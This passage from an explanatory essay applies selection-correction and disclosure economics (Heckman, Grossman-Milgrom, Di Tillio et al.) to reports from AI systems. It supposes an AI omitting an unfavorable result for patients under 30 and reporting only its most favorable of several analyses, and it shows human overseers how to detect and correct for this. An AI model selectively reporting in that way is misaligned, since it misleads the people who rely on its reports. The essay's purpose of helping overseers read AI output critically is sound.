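Suppose the auditor gives the AI a file of 200 suppliers in random order. The AI approves 70% of those in the first half and 30% of those in the second. After trial orders, the approved suppliers from the first half have an average reliability score of 72.5, and those from the second half have an average of 75.8. Because the order was random, the two halves should be equally good overall, so the difference of 3.3 points comes from selection:

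c = 3.3 ÷ (1.16 − 0.50) = 5

average for all 200 suppliers = 72.5 − 5 × 0.50 = 70

The approved suppliers average about 73.5, so the rejected ones must average about 66.5. In this case, the AI chose better suppliers than a random draw would have.

For this calculation, the auditor needs to know how many suppliers were rejected and where they stood in the file. The auditor also needs a variable that affects selection but is unrelated to reliability. Position in a randomly ordered file qualifies, and the experiments with coding agents showed that order can matter a great deal. Fame would not qualify, because famous suppliers may also be more reliable. Without a suitable variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed bell curves.

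Heckman's correction doesn't help a buyer who receives the names of three suppliers and has no list of the others. Even with a full list, it can estimate how good the rejected suppliers are on average, but it can't identify which one the AI should have approved.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a reader can sometimes infer bad news from what a sender chooses not to report. Suppose every supplier knows how its part scored on a test, from 0 to 100, and can publish or withhold the score but can't lie about it.

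If nobody published, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so suppliers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing. The suppliers still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would also gain by publishing. This continues until only a supplier with a score of zero has nothing to gain. Buyers should therefore assume the worst about any supplier that stays silent.

This reasoning requires buyers to know that every supplier has a score. Suppose instead that 25 of 100 suppliers never took the test, and buyers can't tell which ones. Those 25 would average 50 if tested. Among the other 75, suppose the 25 with scores below 33 stay silent. They average about 17, so all 50 silent suppliers together average about 33. A supplier with a score of 20 does better by staying silent, because buyers assume it would score about 33.

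The clinic's manager faces the same uncertainty when the AI's report doesn't mention patients under 30. The omission suggests an unfavorable result if the AI declared in advance that it would test 20 groups including this one; otherwise, the AI may never have run the test. A supplier's absence from a shortlist is even weaker evidence, because the AI may never have thought of that supplier. The theory also assumes that the sender chooses what to show in order to persuade, so it is little help in interpreting accidental omissions.

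The manager can learn more from an omission by asking directly for the result for patients under 30. The AI has the records and can run the test, so if its report still leaves out the result, the manager has good reason to be suspicious.

### How many results did the sender choose from?

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a researcher who shows only the most favorable of several results with one who shows the same number chosen at random. If readers know how many results the researcher chose from, the selected results can be more informative than the random ones.

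Suppose an AI measures the same effect on five separate samples and reports the highest estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reader who knows about the five samples can subtract the average overstatement of 1.16 standard errors. The corrected estimate typically varies by 0.67 standard errors, compared with 1 for a single result chosen at random. Averaging all five results would be better still, because the average varies by only 0.45.

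Selection hurts the reader when errors follow an exponential distribution, in which a few results come out far too high. The highest of five results then varies about 1.2 times as much as one chosen at random. The reader therefore needs to know the shape of the error distribution as well as the number of results.

Di Tillio and colleagues find that not knowing this number tends to hurt the reader, although a selected result can still be better than a random one. They also find that selection can benefit an unsuspecting reader who starts out strongly inclined to reject the claim. The inflated results lead such a reader to accept more true claims, and this benefit can outweigh the harm of accepting more false ones.

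An AI can run another analysis with very little effort, so the number of results it chose from could be very large. If the clinic's manager knows only that the AI chose from between one and 20 results, the right amount to subtract could be anything from zero to 1.87 standard errors.
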